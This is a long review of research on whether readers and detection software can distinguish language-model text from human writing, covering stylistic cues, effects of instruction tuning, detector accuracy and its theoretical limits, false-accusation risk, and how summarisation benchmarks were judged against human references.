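Wang and colleagues also asked ten readers of Chinese, Russian or Arabic whether they preferred the human text, the model's original version, the version from the improved prompt, or none of them. They chose the human text about half the time. This is the even split between human and machine described earlier, but choosing at random among the three texts would have produced the human one only a third of the time. The human texts therefore did rather better than either machine version alone.

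Readers varied widely in whether they preferred human or machine text. On 300 questions from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, one reader preferred the human answer seven times and another 284 times. Chinese readers mostly preferred human essays, which they found more coherent and sincere, while Russian and Arabic readers leaned towards the machine texts. On 100 Zhihu questions that called for emotional support, several readers preferred the model's answers, partly because some of the human answers were mean-spirited.

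According to the paper's abstract, readers are especially likely to prefer machine text when they can't identify its source. The evidence for this is thin, and the researchers list the link between recognition and preference as a question for future work. Readers had recognised nearly all the Zhihu answers in the earlier test, so many probably knew which text they were choosing.

### Why these readers did better than untrained ones

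Practice is the best-supported explanation for why some readers recognize language-model text better than others. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison on HC3, an early collection of ChatGPT answers, in which frequent users of language models were right about 90% of the time, while people who had rarely or never used one were right 48% of the time. Both groups read the same kind of text from the same model, so differences in genre or model can't explain the gap.

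People who choose to use language models may differ from others in other ways. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* avoids this problem by randomly assigning 254 Czech speakers to two groups. Each person saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. One group learned the right answer after each pair, and the other only at the end. The first group became more accurate and better at judging its own accuracy, while the other group made the most errors when they felt surest. The five freelancers got no feedback during their test, but people who edit ChatGPT's drafts for a living get a kind of feedback at work, because they always know where the drafts came from.

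Knowing the subject is not enough to reliably tell generated text from human writing. Ramos's review describes eight experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery who struggled to recognise generated abstracts, and running coaches who often could not tell a generated half-marathon plan from an expert's.

Length and genre also mattered. The articles Russell and colleagues used averaged roughly 600 to 800 words, compared with 50 to 100 words in the main experiments with untrained readers. A person who knows many warning signs has a good chance of finding several in 700 words, but almost no chance in a tweet. News and student essays were easy for the researchers in Wang and colleagues' study, while encyclopedia passages were hard.

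Both teams also wanted to find the upper limit of what people can do, so they recruited a small number of promising readers. Their figures therefore describe skilled readers rather than the general public, who scored 50–60% in the larger experiments. Neither team tested a model released after 2024.

### The cues they used

Russell and colleagues collected 1,500 explanations from the five readers and had GPT-4o sort them by kind of cue. About 53% mentioned vocabulary, 36% sentence structure, 25% grammar and punctuation, and 24% originality. The reasons readers gave may not be what decided their verdicts.

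The models' stock vocabulary includes "testament", "tapestry", "vibrant", "crucial" and "delve". The readers' guide lists about a hundred such words, some as ordinary as "health" and "role", so a single one is weak evidence. When the readers mistook human writing for a model's, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word like "crucial". Names and verbs can also be clues. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, but only one of the five readers noticed. Human journalists repeat "says", while the models tend to use "notes" or "explains".

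Model-written sentences and articles often follow a formula too. Readers pointed to the pattern "it's not just this, it's this", to lists of exactly three things, and to quotations that always came at the end of a paragraph. In Chinese student essays, models ordered their points with "first", "then" and "finally". Their summaries of peer reviews had headings for strengths and weaknesses, which human reviewers rarely used.

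Models also tend to end articles with a vague, hopeful summary, while human journalists often stop without one. One GPT-4o article ended with a "testament" that served as a beacon of hope. The only model-written article that most of the readers missed, an o1-pro piece about the search for a hidden planet, ends with "the human desire to uncover the unseen". The three readers who missed it had mostly been looking at vocabulary and sentence structure.

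Readers also often complained that model text lacked concrete detail. The Hindi and Russian readers found more names, dates, figures and cited sources in human news. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found the same difference in scientific writing, where dates were more typical of human text and models often removed references when asked to improve a draft. Overall, though, its style measurements separated human and model text only weakly, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

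The last cue, a lack of variety, is harder to see in a single text. Human texts in Wang and colleagues' collections differed widely in length, tone and layout, while each model's texts resembled one another. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times in a large collection of model text and 870 times in the human one, and found that people used a wider range of words and phrases. Within a single text, though, a model's vocabulary can be more varied than a person's. In one group of texts in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, the model texts scored about 191 on a measure of vocabulary variety and the human texts about 97. A model can use many different words in one article and then use the same ones in the next. Experience may matter so much because only someone who has read many model texts can notice what they have in common.

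### Measuring the style directly

Readers' impressions could be wrong, so it helps to check them by counting. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 English texts in six genres, from academic papers to television scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text, gave a model the first, and asked for 500 more words in the same style, so that they could compare the model's continuation with the second passage. They did this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3, and kept the 8,290 texts for which every model gave a usable answer.

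One study measured 66 features of grammar and style in passages by people and by GPT-4o, using a list that the linguist Douglas Biber had compiled to compare kinds of writing. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" or "robustness", 2.1 times as often, but passive verbs that don't name who did the action about half as often. It used "camaraderie" 162 times and "tapestry" 155 times as often as people, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. Such words can be normal in a novel, but GPT-4o used them in every genre.

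A program trained on the 66 features then classified each passage as the work of one of the six models or a person. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model. It labeled only 4.2% of model passages as human and 9.8% of human passages as a model's. So the differences are large and present in most passages, even though the models were given 500 words of the person's own writing to imitate.

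The style carries over only partly from one model to another. When Reinhart and colleagues applied their programs to scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, accuracy dropped a lot, though programs trained on instruction-tuned models still beat guessing. This matches the trouble Reader 2 had with Claude. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (November 2026) found that reviews by six current models still fall into separate clusters, so newer models seem to keep their own recognisable styles.

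### Does instruction tuning move models away from human style?

Instruction tuning clearly made text easier to recognise as machine-written, at least in Meta's Llama 3 family, where Reinhart and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions. The base models used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions overused participles, abstract nouns and certain favourite words. A simple statistical model that compared one source with human text was right about 75% of the time for the base models and typically 93–98% for the tuned ones. The 70-billion-parameter version was no closer to human style than the 8-billion one.

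The comparison somewhat favours the base models, because they were trained to continue passages. A tuned model treats the passage as a request, and the tuned Llama sometimes opened with a remark such as "Here is the continuation of the text". Base models also produce odd text, and one repeated the name Deborah 308 times in a single document. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the comparison for GPT-4o, because the company has not released the base model.

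Other, less direct evidence supports this. Gude, Santos-Rios and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared model-written news with New York Times articles from two different years. The human articles had hardly changed between those years, but the tuned models used a narrower range of grammar, and especially of words, than the untuned ones. The tuned models were also newer, so tuning may not be the only cause. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, and 33% more adjectives. Even when people asked only for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%.

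### How tuning can raise ratings and make text easier to recognise

Training on raters' preferences can make text both more popular and easier to recognise. Suppose, for example, that 20% of human articles end on a cheerful summary and that a base model imitates this rate. Suppose also that raters prefer the cheerful ending in 60% of comparisons between otherwise equal articles, which is odds of 1.5 to 1.

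The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback sets the reward model's score against a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities. If training finds the best balance, the probability of each text becomes

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Reward models normally treat the difference between two scores as the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one text to the other. The odds of a cheerful ending therefore grow by a factor of 1.5^(1/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to about 14 to 1, and the model now ends 94% of its articles cheerfully.

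In a comparison between one of these articles and a human one, the ending alone would lead raters to choose the model's about 57% of the time. A reader who knows about the habit, and answers "model" whenever an article ends cheerfully, would be right about 87% of the time on single texts, while a reader who doesn't know about it would still be guessing. The raters have no reason to object to the habit, because they see only a few answers to one question at a time and can't tell that the last thousand articles all ended the same way.

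No one knows how much of the real style arises this way. The account fits the tidy structure, the upbeat endings, and OpenAI's remark that its trainers preferred longer answers. It is less convincing for "tapestry", since nobody has shown that raters like the word. The example answers used in tuning may also have contributed. Reinhart and colleagues note that companies don't document the process well enough to find the cause.

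In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of American creative writing programs and three instruction-tuned models to write passages of up to 450 words in the manner of well-known authors. Other readers then chose between a human and a machine passage without knowing which was which. The 516 general readers preferred the models' passages for writing quality, with odds 1.82 times as high as for the human ones, but the 28 readers with creative writing degrees preferred the human passages at odds of nearly eight to one.

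The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 individual authors, which pushed it back towards imitating text. The trained writers now slightly preferred the machine's passages, general readers preferred them by a wider margin, and the share that a leading detector flagged fell from 97% to 3%. Part of the reason was that the new passages had fewer clichés. Further training largely removed the recognisable style, so that style seems to come from how companies tune their models. Both groups of readers also liked the passages better without it.

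## Can software tell the difference?

Detection software relies on much the same differences that experienced readers notice, but it can process thousands of texts an hour. A detector gives each text a score and labels the text machine-written if the score passes a threshold. The score may measure how predictable the text is to a language model, or it may come from a program trained on labelled examples. It can also be a strong language model's answer to the question of who wrote the text.

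### Scoring how predictable a text is

Anyone who can run a language model can run it over a finished text and read off the probability it gives to each word the writer actually chose. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)),

where n is the number of words and p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) is the probability of word number i given all the words before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely words. Take four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25. Their perplexity is about 3.2. If the writer had replaced the second word with one whose probability was 0.0001, the perplexity would be about 21.

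Model-written text consists mostly of likely words, so it scores low. People choose unlikely words more often. This gap would vanish for a perfectly trained base model, but instruction tuning widens it by concentrating probability on a few favoured options, as in the example of cheerful endings.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a refinement called DetectGPT, which changes a text slightly in many ways and checks how each change affects its probability. A model's own text tends to be near a peak in probability, so nearly every change makes it less probable, whereas changes to a human text can move the probability either way.

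None of this requires training examples. But companies rarely publish their models' full probabilities, so a detector usually has to use a different model as a stand-in. Some human writing is also very predictable, either because it appears many times in the stand-in's training data, as a famous speech might, or because the writer uses common words in simple sentences.

### Training a classifier

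A classifier is a program that learns from examples how to sort things. Developers collect texts by people and texts by many models, preferably on the same subjects and of similar length, so that the program can't rely on those differences to sort them. A neural network, often a small language model itself, turns each text into a number between 0 and 1. The developers train the network until the number is close to 1 for the models' texts and close to 0 for the human ones. They then run it on human texts they didn't use in training, and set the threshold for flagging a text high enough that it flags very few of them.

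Pangram, a commercial detector from Pangram Labs, splits any document over 400 words into windows, scores each one and combines the results, according to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), which used it on financial analysts' reports. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) counted a book as free of AI text only if Pangram labelled every window human. This rule is strict for long texts. If a detector wrongly flagged one human window in a thousand, a human-written novel of 200 windows would have an 18% chance of at least one flagged window. The false positive rate in Pangram's own technical report on the detector's fourth version, cited in *SnapJudge* (2026), is 0.004%. If that rate holds for single windows, the chance falls below 1%.

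### Asking a language model

In May 2026 somebody accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, though the author was later cleared of misconduct. The literary magazine Granta, which had published the story, investigated by asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine. Earlier research supported the criticism, since language models had done worse than trained classifiers at detecting AI text.

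*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes Granta as a few months early. Each model received a single document and one fixed prompt, with no examples or web access, and had to judge who came up with the ideas and, separately, who wrote the prose. It first listed its observations, each with a quotation, the source it pointed to, its strength and the reason. It then weighed them, named the decisive factor and estimated the share of AI in the ideas and in the prose from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counted as AI. The order seems to matter. On texts in which a model had written up a person's ideas, asking for observations before the verdict raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol about who had the ideas by more than ten points.

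Unlike most classifiers, a language model also generates reasons for its classification. These reasons included vague, hedged claims as signs of AI prose and exact factual detail as a sign of human ideas, similar to what the experienced readers reported. For a given text, different models mostly gave the same evidence but agreed less on which piece was decisive.

### Whether detection can work in principle

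In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argued that detection must get harder as models improve, whatever the method. They judged detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen model text higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Their proof is short. The gap between the two sources on any property of a text, including whether a detector flags it, is at most the total variation distance (TV). So for any detector and any threshold

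true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

If you plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, the AUROC is the area under the curve. The inequality means that even the best curve leaves out a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, and so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of model and human text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. A detector can catch 90% of model texts while flagging 1% of human ones only if the TV is at least 0.89.

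The inequality holds for any two sources of text, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that TV shrinks as models get better at imitating people. Sadasivan and colleagues could not measure this directly because there are too many possible texts. Instead, they trained small networks on three-word sequences from an artificial language, where they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks matched the language more closely. For real text, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each word with its group, and compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text. The distance again fell as the models grew.

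That is weak evidence about current models. GPT-2 is a base model, and the tuned models people use write less like people than base models do. Reducing a vocabulary to five groups also hides most differences, so the true distance could be much larger than the estimate and might not shrink when the estimate does.

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the inequality but think the conclusion is too pessimistic because it concerns a single text. Someone who wants to know whether a program runs a social media account can collect hundreds of posts. Each extra post can only increase the total variation distance between a human collection and a machine one, and that distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows. Detection is therefore possible with enough texts whenever the TV for a single text is above zero. In their theorem, the number of texts required grows in proportion to 1/TV².

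Suppose that 55% of a model's posts and 45% of a person's end with a question, and that nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, and the AUROC for one post is 0.55. Counting how many of 100 posts end with a question raises the AUROC to about 0.92, and using 400 posts raises it to over 0.99. If the shares were 52.5% and 47.5%, it would take 400 posts to reach 0.92.

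This proof assumes that all the texts come from the same source, that they are independent of each other, and that the detector knows exactly how probable each text is under each possible source. A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption, but the detector then needs more sentences, because sentences on the same topic provide overlapping evidence. Real detectors will need even more, because nobody knows the exact probabilities.

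Chakraborty and colleagues backed the theory with experiments on news, Wikipedia passages and other texts. A simple word-counting classifier improved from an AUROC of 73% to 97% when it got two passages from the same source instead of one. They also estimated that the best possible detector would improve from 58% to 97% as they moved from comparing single words to six-word phrases. This result is less convincing, because hardly any six-word phrase occurs twice in a few hundred passages, so two sets of human passages might well look almost as different by this measure.

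The two proofs are consistent because they describe different situations. The hard case is a teacher with one essay. The student may have written earlier essays without help, so the teacher can't simply add them to the evidence, and any extra evidence has to come from the essay's length. Whether one essay is enough depends on how large TV is for ordinary essays and ordinary models, which has to be measured by experiment.

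### Four detectors on everyday writing

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Their 1,992 passages covered news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. They paired verified human texts with versions written by four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

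Pangram made almost no errors of either kind on medium and long passages. On short passages, Pangram's error rates generally stayed below 1%, according to the news site The Decoder, though it missed 2% of restaurant reviews written by Gemini. GPTZero and OriginalityAI wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts. The open-source classifier was close to useless. Open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to an October 2025 summary by BFI, the University of Chicago institute that issued the paper.

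These rates depend on the thresholds. For the main comparison, Jabarian and Imas gave each detector the threshold that produced the largest difference between its true and false positive rates. If they chose it on the same passages, the results slightly overstate every detector's performance. They also made a comparison closer to how a school or an employer would decide. They capped the false positive rate at the highest level the user would tolerate, set each detector's threshold to meet that cap, and measured how much model text it still caught. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram met it without losing much of its ability to catch model text. It was also the cheapest, costing about half as much as OriginalityAI per model text correctly flagged.

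The sample is too small to show how close to zero Pangram's false positive rate is. It includes about 2,000 human passages, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. Even zero errors in 2,000 passages would be compatible with a true rate of 0.15%.

### Language models catch up with trained detectors

Desai and colleagues used a much larger collection of 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and web pages. People alone wrote 11,689 of these, and models alone wrote 16,149. Nearly all the rest combined a person's ideas or draft with a model's prose. They calculated the false positive rate from the 9,687 human texts in English.

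| | Fully model-written texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% |

Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught about 97% of the fully model-written texts. Carbon wrongly flagged one human text and Pangram none, which is too small a difference to show that Pangram makes fewer such errors. Carbon's true rate of flagging human texts could be as high as about 0.06%. At the same 0.5 cut-off, Sol and Opus caught slightly more model-written texts but flagged about ten times as many human texts as Carbon. DeepSeek's model, whose weights anyone can download, was far worse than the others at recognizing human texts.

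This ability is new. Desai and colleagues ran 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 on a smaller sample of 860 documents. The accuracy of the prose verdicts, averaged over the different combinations of human and AI work, was 55% for GPT-4o in 2024, barely above guessing. It rose to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Accuracy closely tracked the models' general ability, and the researchers suggest that models can now detect machine text partly because the web text they are trained on contains so much of it. The models have also become cheap detectors, with Sol costing $27 per thousand documents at standard prices, compared with $376 for Pangram.

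One author works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, so a more independent check is useful. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) provides one for human writing. Its researchers ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when they expected almost no machine text, and it flagged two of them. A freely available detector had flagged 1,593 of the same pages.

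Models might also have done well because they had seen these public datasets in training, labels included. Desai and colleagues tested this with 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Another possible shortcut is the date, since a text from 2015 can't be ChatGPT's. This argument appeared in 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations of human texts. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, the three strongest models they tested changed at most four of their verdicts on each question, no more than when given the same prompt twice.

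If a detector catches 97% of model texts and flags almost no human ones, then by the inequality above, TV is at least about 0.97 for the texts in the test. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but their responses to ordinary prompts still don't have the low TV from human text that the pessimistic argument requires.

### What an error rate means for honest writers

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which a model wrote 1,000, and its detector catches 97% of those, or 970. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector also flags 90 of the 9,000 honest writers, so about one accusation in twelve is false. With a rate of 0.01%, it flags about one honest writer.

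The share of false accusations also depends on how many people cheat. If p is the share of essays a model wrote, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of accusations that are false = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pt).

If a model wrote only 100 of the 10,000 essays, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag 97 of them, along with 99 of the 9,900 that people wrote. People would have written more than half of the flagged essays, even though the detector's error rates had not changed.

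The risk of a false accusation grows with the number of essays a student hands in. If errors are independent, someone who writes 40 honest essays for a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false accusation at a false positive rate of 1%, and a 0.4% chance at 0.01%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a detector is likely to keep flagging a person whose style resembles a model's. A second flagged essay therefore adds less evidence than it seems to, and that person's own false positive rate could be many times the average.

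### Where detectors still fail

Short texts are a problem for most detectors, as the theory predicts, because they contain little evidence. Jabarian and Imas judged GPTZero and OriginalityAI unsuitable for passages under 50 words, though Pangram did surprisingly well on them.

People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple sentences, which lowers perplexity, so detectors that rely on predictability will flag them more often than native speakers. Geng and Poibeau cite evidence of this bias from 2023, and a 2025 test in which every detector's verdicts varied strongly with the writer's level of English. The bias seems to have shrunk in the best classifiers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* reports fewer false positives on non-native English in the May 2026 version of Pangram, and Pangram flagged none of the 657 essays by English learners in Desai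 and colleagues' human texts. But zero errors in 657 essays can't rule out a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and the essays were public, so Pangram's developers may have trained on them.

Detectors still miss many machine texts in languages other than English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English machine texts, and the freely available detector caught 36%. Desai and colleagues excluded non-English human texts from their false positive rates because they suspected that some involved machine translation, so their 0.01% rate applies only to English.

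A detector may also be used on text from a model, or on a kind of document, that it was not built for. Geng and Poibeau mention that Binoculars, a detector that scores how predictable text is, had an AUROC of at least 88% for several models but only 55% for Claude. Mathematics in PDF files is also a problem because formulas often come out garbled when software extracts the text. In *SnapJudge*, Pangram 4 caught only 32% of model-written proofs from such files. Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 warns of PDF errors and excludes translations and reference lists from the detector's intended use (*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, 2026).

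New models may also raise the false positive rate, or appear to. Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram labelled human, about fifty times its rate on the older texts. Some of these may be errors by Carbon, and others may be articles by new models that Pangram missed, but no one can check because nobody knows for certain who wrote them.

People who disguise model text can get it past many detectors, though some detectors catch much more of it than others. The prompt also affects detection, even when no one is trying to deceive. The research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai in July 2026 and found that they rarely flagged human writing but sometimes missed text in which a model imitated a particular author.

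Lightly edited text is also difficult to classify because people disagree about the right answer. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, including a set in which the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. By that definition, Carbon, Sol and Opus got 81–83% of such cases right. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after more editing, so the researchers did not score it on these cases.

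Geng and Poibeau give the example of a researcher who uses a model to translate or polish a paper about their own work. They conclude that a detector's result should never decide a misconduct case. They based this partly on the risk of false positives, which is a weaker argument now, at least for long English texts and the best detectors. But their example still holds, because a detector could correctly report that a model had rewritten the paper when the researcher had broken no rule.

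## What happened to summarisation when models matched the human reference?

For about two decades, researchers have mostly judged summarisation programs by comparing their output with a reference summary written by a person. In 2022 and 2023, several teams reported that the reference was no longer clearly better than the program's summary, and one team concluded that most research on summarisation had become unnecessary. In 2026, another team tested much newer models and concluded that people still write better summaries. The teams used different human summaries, judges and source texts, which explains much of the disagreement.

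### How ROUGE scores a summary

The usual score is ROUGE, which dates from 2004 and measures how many words two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that appear in both, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L takes the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, allowing gaps. Each becomes a number between 0 and 1 by the formula

score = 2 × matches / (length of the summary + length of the reference),

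where length means the number of words, or of word pairs for ROUGE-2. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is "The city council voted on Monday to close the old library", which has 11 words. One program writes "Councillors decided this week to shut a historic library". This nine-word summary gives nearly the same news but shares only "to" and "library" with the reference. ROUGE-1 is therefore 2 × 2 / (9 + 11), or 0.20. ROUGE-L is also 0.20, and ROUGE-2 is zero. A second program writes "The city council voted on Monday to keep the old library". This reports the opposite decision, but ten of its 11 words match, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 0.91 and ROUGE-2 is 0.80.

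Researchers knew that such cases occur and relied on averages over hundreds of documents. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) cites earlier research that suggested an average gap of five points or more usually matched people's preferences. ROUGE also stayed popular, appearing in 79% of the summarisation papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 (Casola, Liu and colleagues, *References Matter*, 2025).

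The same team measured how much the score depends on whose summary serves as the reference. They took three datasets with several human summaries per document and scored each human summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 out of 100, about as low as the paraphrase about the library scored. They also drew one reference per document at random, ranked 20 programs by their scores, and repeated this 100 times. For ROUGE-1, two such rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.51, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Swapping one set of human summaries for another therefore reverses the order of about one in four pairs of programs.

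### Readers' choices against the automatic scores

Goyal and colleagues compared text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, with BRIO, which held the best published scores on two standard news datasets, and T0, an instruction-tuned model whose training had included those datasets. They used 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from March to June 2022, because the models might have seen older ones in training. Each model summarised CNN articles in about three sentences and BBC articles in one. Three crowd workers per article picked the best and worst summaries, based on what they would like to see when browsing the web.

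By majority vote of three readers, GPT-3.5 wrote the best summary for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones. The runners-up were BRIO with 36% on CNN and T0 with 30% on the BBC. But all three readers agreed that GPT-3.5's summary was best for fewer than 30% of the articles, and for more than 60% at least one preferred the runner-up's. GPT-3.5 wrote longer sentences, so its CNN summaries averaged about 68 words, compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0. Some readers may have preferred its summaries because they included more of the story.

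ROUGE ranked the programs differently from the readers. On 500 older CNN articles, GPT-3.5 scored 24.7 on ROUGE-L and BRIO scored 31.4. On XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, GPT-3.5 scored 20.6 and BRIO scored 41.0, although readers of the BBC summaries had named BRIO's the worst more often than any other. Both gaps are well over five points and favour the wrong program, because BRIO had learned to imitate the references while GPT-3.5 was writing what a user would ask for.

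Automatic scores that compare a summary with the article itself, and so need no reference, also failed. Fact-checking programs scored GPT-3.5 low on three of the four datasets, though the researchers rarely found an error when they read its summaries. Developers had trained some of these checkers on the old reference summaries as examples of good work, and had tested the others only on programs that imitate such references.

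This experiment showed that GPT-3.5 beat other programs at summarisation and that the standard scores couldn't detect this. None of the readers saw a human summary, so how the model compared with people was still open.

### Where the human references came from

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate the human references as well as the models' summaries. They used 100 articles from each of the two most popular datasets, CNN/DM and XSum. Three crowd workers rated every summary for faithfulness (yes or no) and for coherence and relevance (from 1 to 5). The table shows some of the average ratings for models given only an instruction to summarise.

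| Writer | CNN/DM: faithfulness | CNN/DM: relevance | XSum: faithfulness | XSum: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.84 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3 base model, 175 billion parameters | 0.76 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 3.52 |
| Instruction-tuned, 350 million parameters | 0.88 | 4.26 | 0.81 | 3.87 |
| Instruction-tuned, 175 billion parameters | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.28 |

The faithfulness score of 0.37 means that readers found only about a third of XSum's human references to be faithful to the article. It is little evidence about the accuracy of BBC journalists, because the references in XSum and CNN/DM weren't written as summaries. CNN/DM uses the bullet points that accompany articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites, while XSum uses the opening sentence of each BBC story and deletes it from the article. If only the opening sentence gives a person's first name or the date of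 a crash, readers will find no support for that detail in the rest of the story, but most of the sentences they judged unfaithful were probably true.

Models learn to write unfaithful summaries from the data. BRIO and another model trained on XSum scored 0.58 and 0.57 for faithfulness. The largest tuned model's faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77 when it was given five XSum references as examples. ROUGE-L gives higher scores to summaries that resemble the references. Across the models, its correlation with readers' faithfulness ratings on XSum was −0.27, so models with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be slightly less faithful.

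Instruction tuning mattered more than size. The smallest tuned model, with about 350 million parameters, beat a base model 500 times larger on every measure. The base model often failed to follow the instruction, and once followed its summary with a question about the article's main idea. Given five examples, it came close to the tuned models on CNN/DM, scoring 0.99 for faithfulness and 4.34 for relevance. So the large base model could already summarise, and mainly lacked a clear indication that the task was to write a summary.

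### Freelance writers against the model

To get a fairer human standard, Zhang and colleagues paid six freelance writers $4 per article to summarise 100 of the articles in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Three writers summarised each article. The largest tuned model tended to exceed its word limit, so the researchers asked it for 25 words to roughly match the length of the freelancers' summaries.

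Crowd workers rated the freelancers' summaries 0.93 for faithfulness on average, compared with 0.98 for the model's and 0.64 for the scraped references. The freelancers scored slightly higher than the model on coherence (4.39 to 4.26) and slightly lower on relevance (4.26 to 4.40). Six judges then compared 100 pairs of freelancer and model summaries and chose each about equally often. The judges agreed hardly more than chance would produce, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07. Each had a steady preference for one side, and these preferences cancelled out, much as they did among the readers of Zhihu answers.

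The two kinds of summary were easy to tell apart by how much they copied from the article. The model's copied passages averaged 12 words and the freelancers' averaged two. Copying probably helps with faithfulness, since a sentence lifted from the article can hardly contradict it. Judges found the freelancers' summaries more informative only 51.1% of the time, although the researchers had expected their rewording to fit more facts into 50 words. One judge, who had also worked as a writer on the project and paraphrased heavily in that role, still preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time.

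ROUGE also became more useful when the freelancers' summaries served as references. Its correlation with faithfulness on XSum changed from negative to clearly positive. The researchers still thought that summarising single news articles might have reached its limit as a test, because the remaining differences depended so much on the judge's taste.

### "Summarization is (almost) dead"

In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) compared summaries by text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human references and with the output of one or two programs trained for each task. There were five tasks: summarising one news story, several stories together, a dialogue, a piece of program code, and an English story with the summary in Chinese. Each task used 50 new items from after September 2021, when the training data of OpenAI's models ended. Two graduate students per task compared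 the summaries in pairs and picked the better one overall. They preferred the language models' summaries to the human references in all five tasks.

Annotators then marked every sentence in the human and GPT-4 summaries that contained a hallucination, meaning a claim the source did not support. In the summaries of several news stories, they found 62 such sentences in the human summaries and five in GPT-4's. The paper also reports what share of these were extrinsic, meaning they added information missing from the source. The rest were inconsistent with the source. Combining the counts with the shares gives this breakdown.

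| Task | Human: added | Human: inconsistent | GPT-4: added | GPT-4: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One news story | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Several news stories | 45 | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| English story in Chinese | 5 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Dialogue | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Program code | 41 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| All tasks | 107 | 44 | 17 | 26 |

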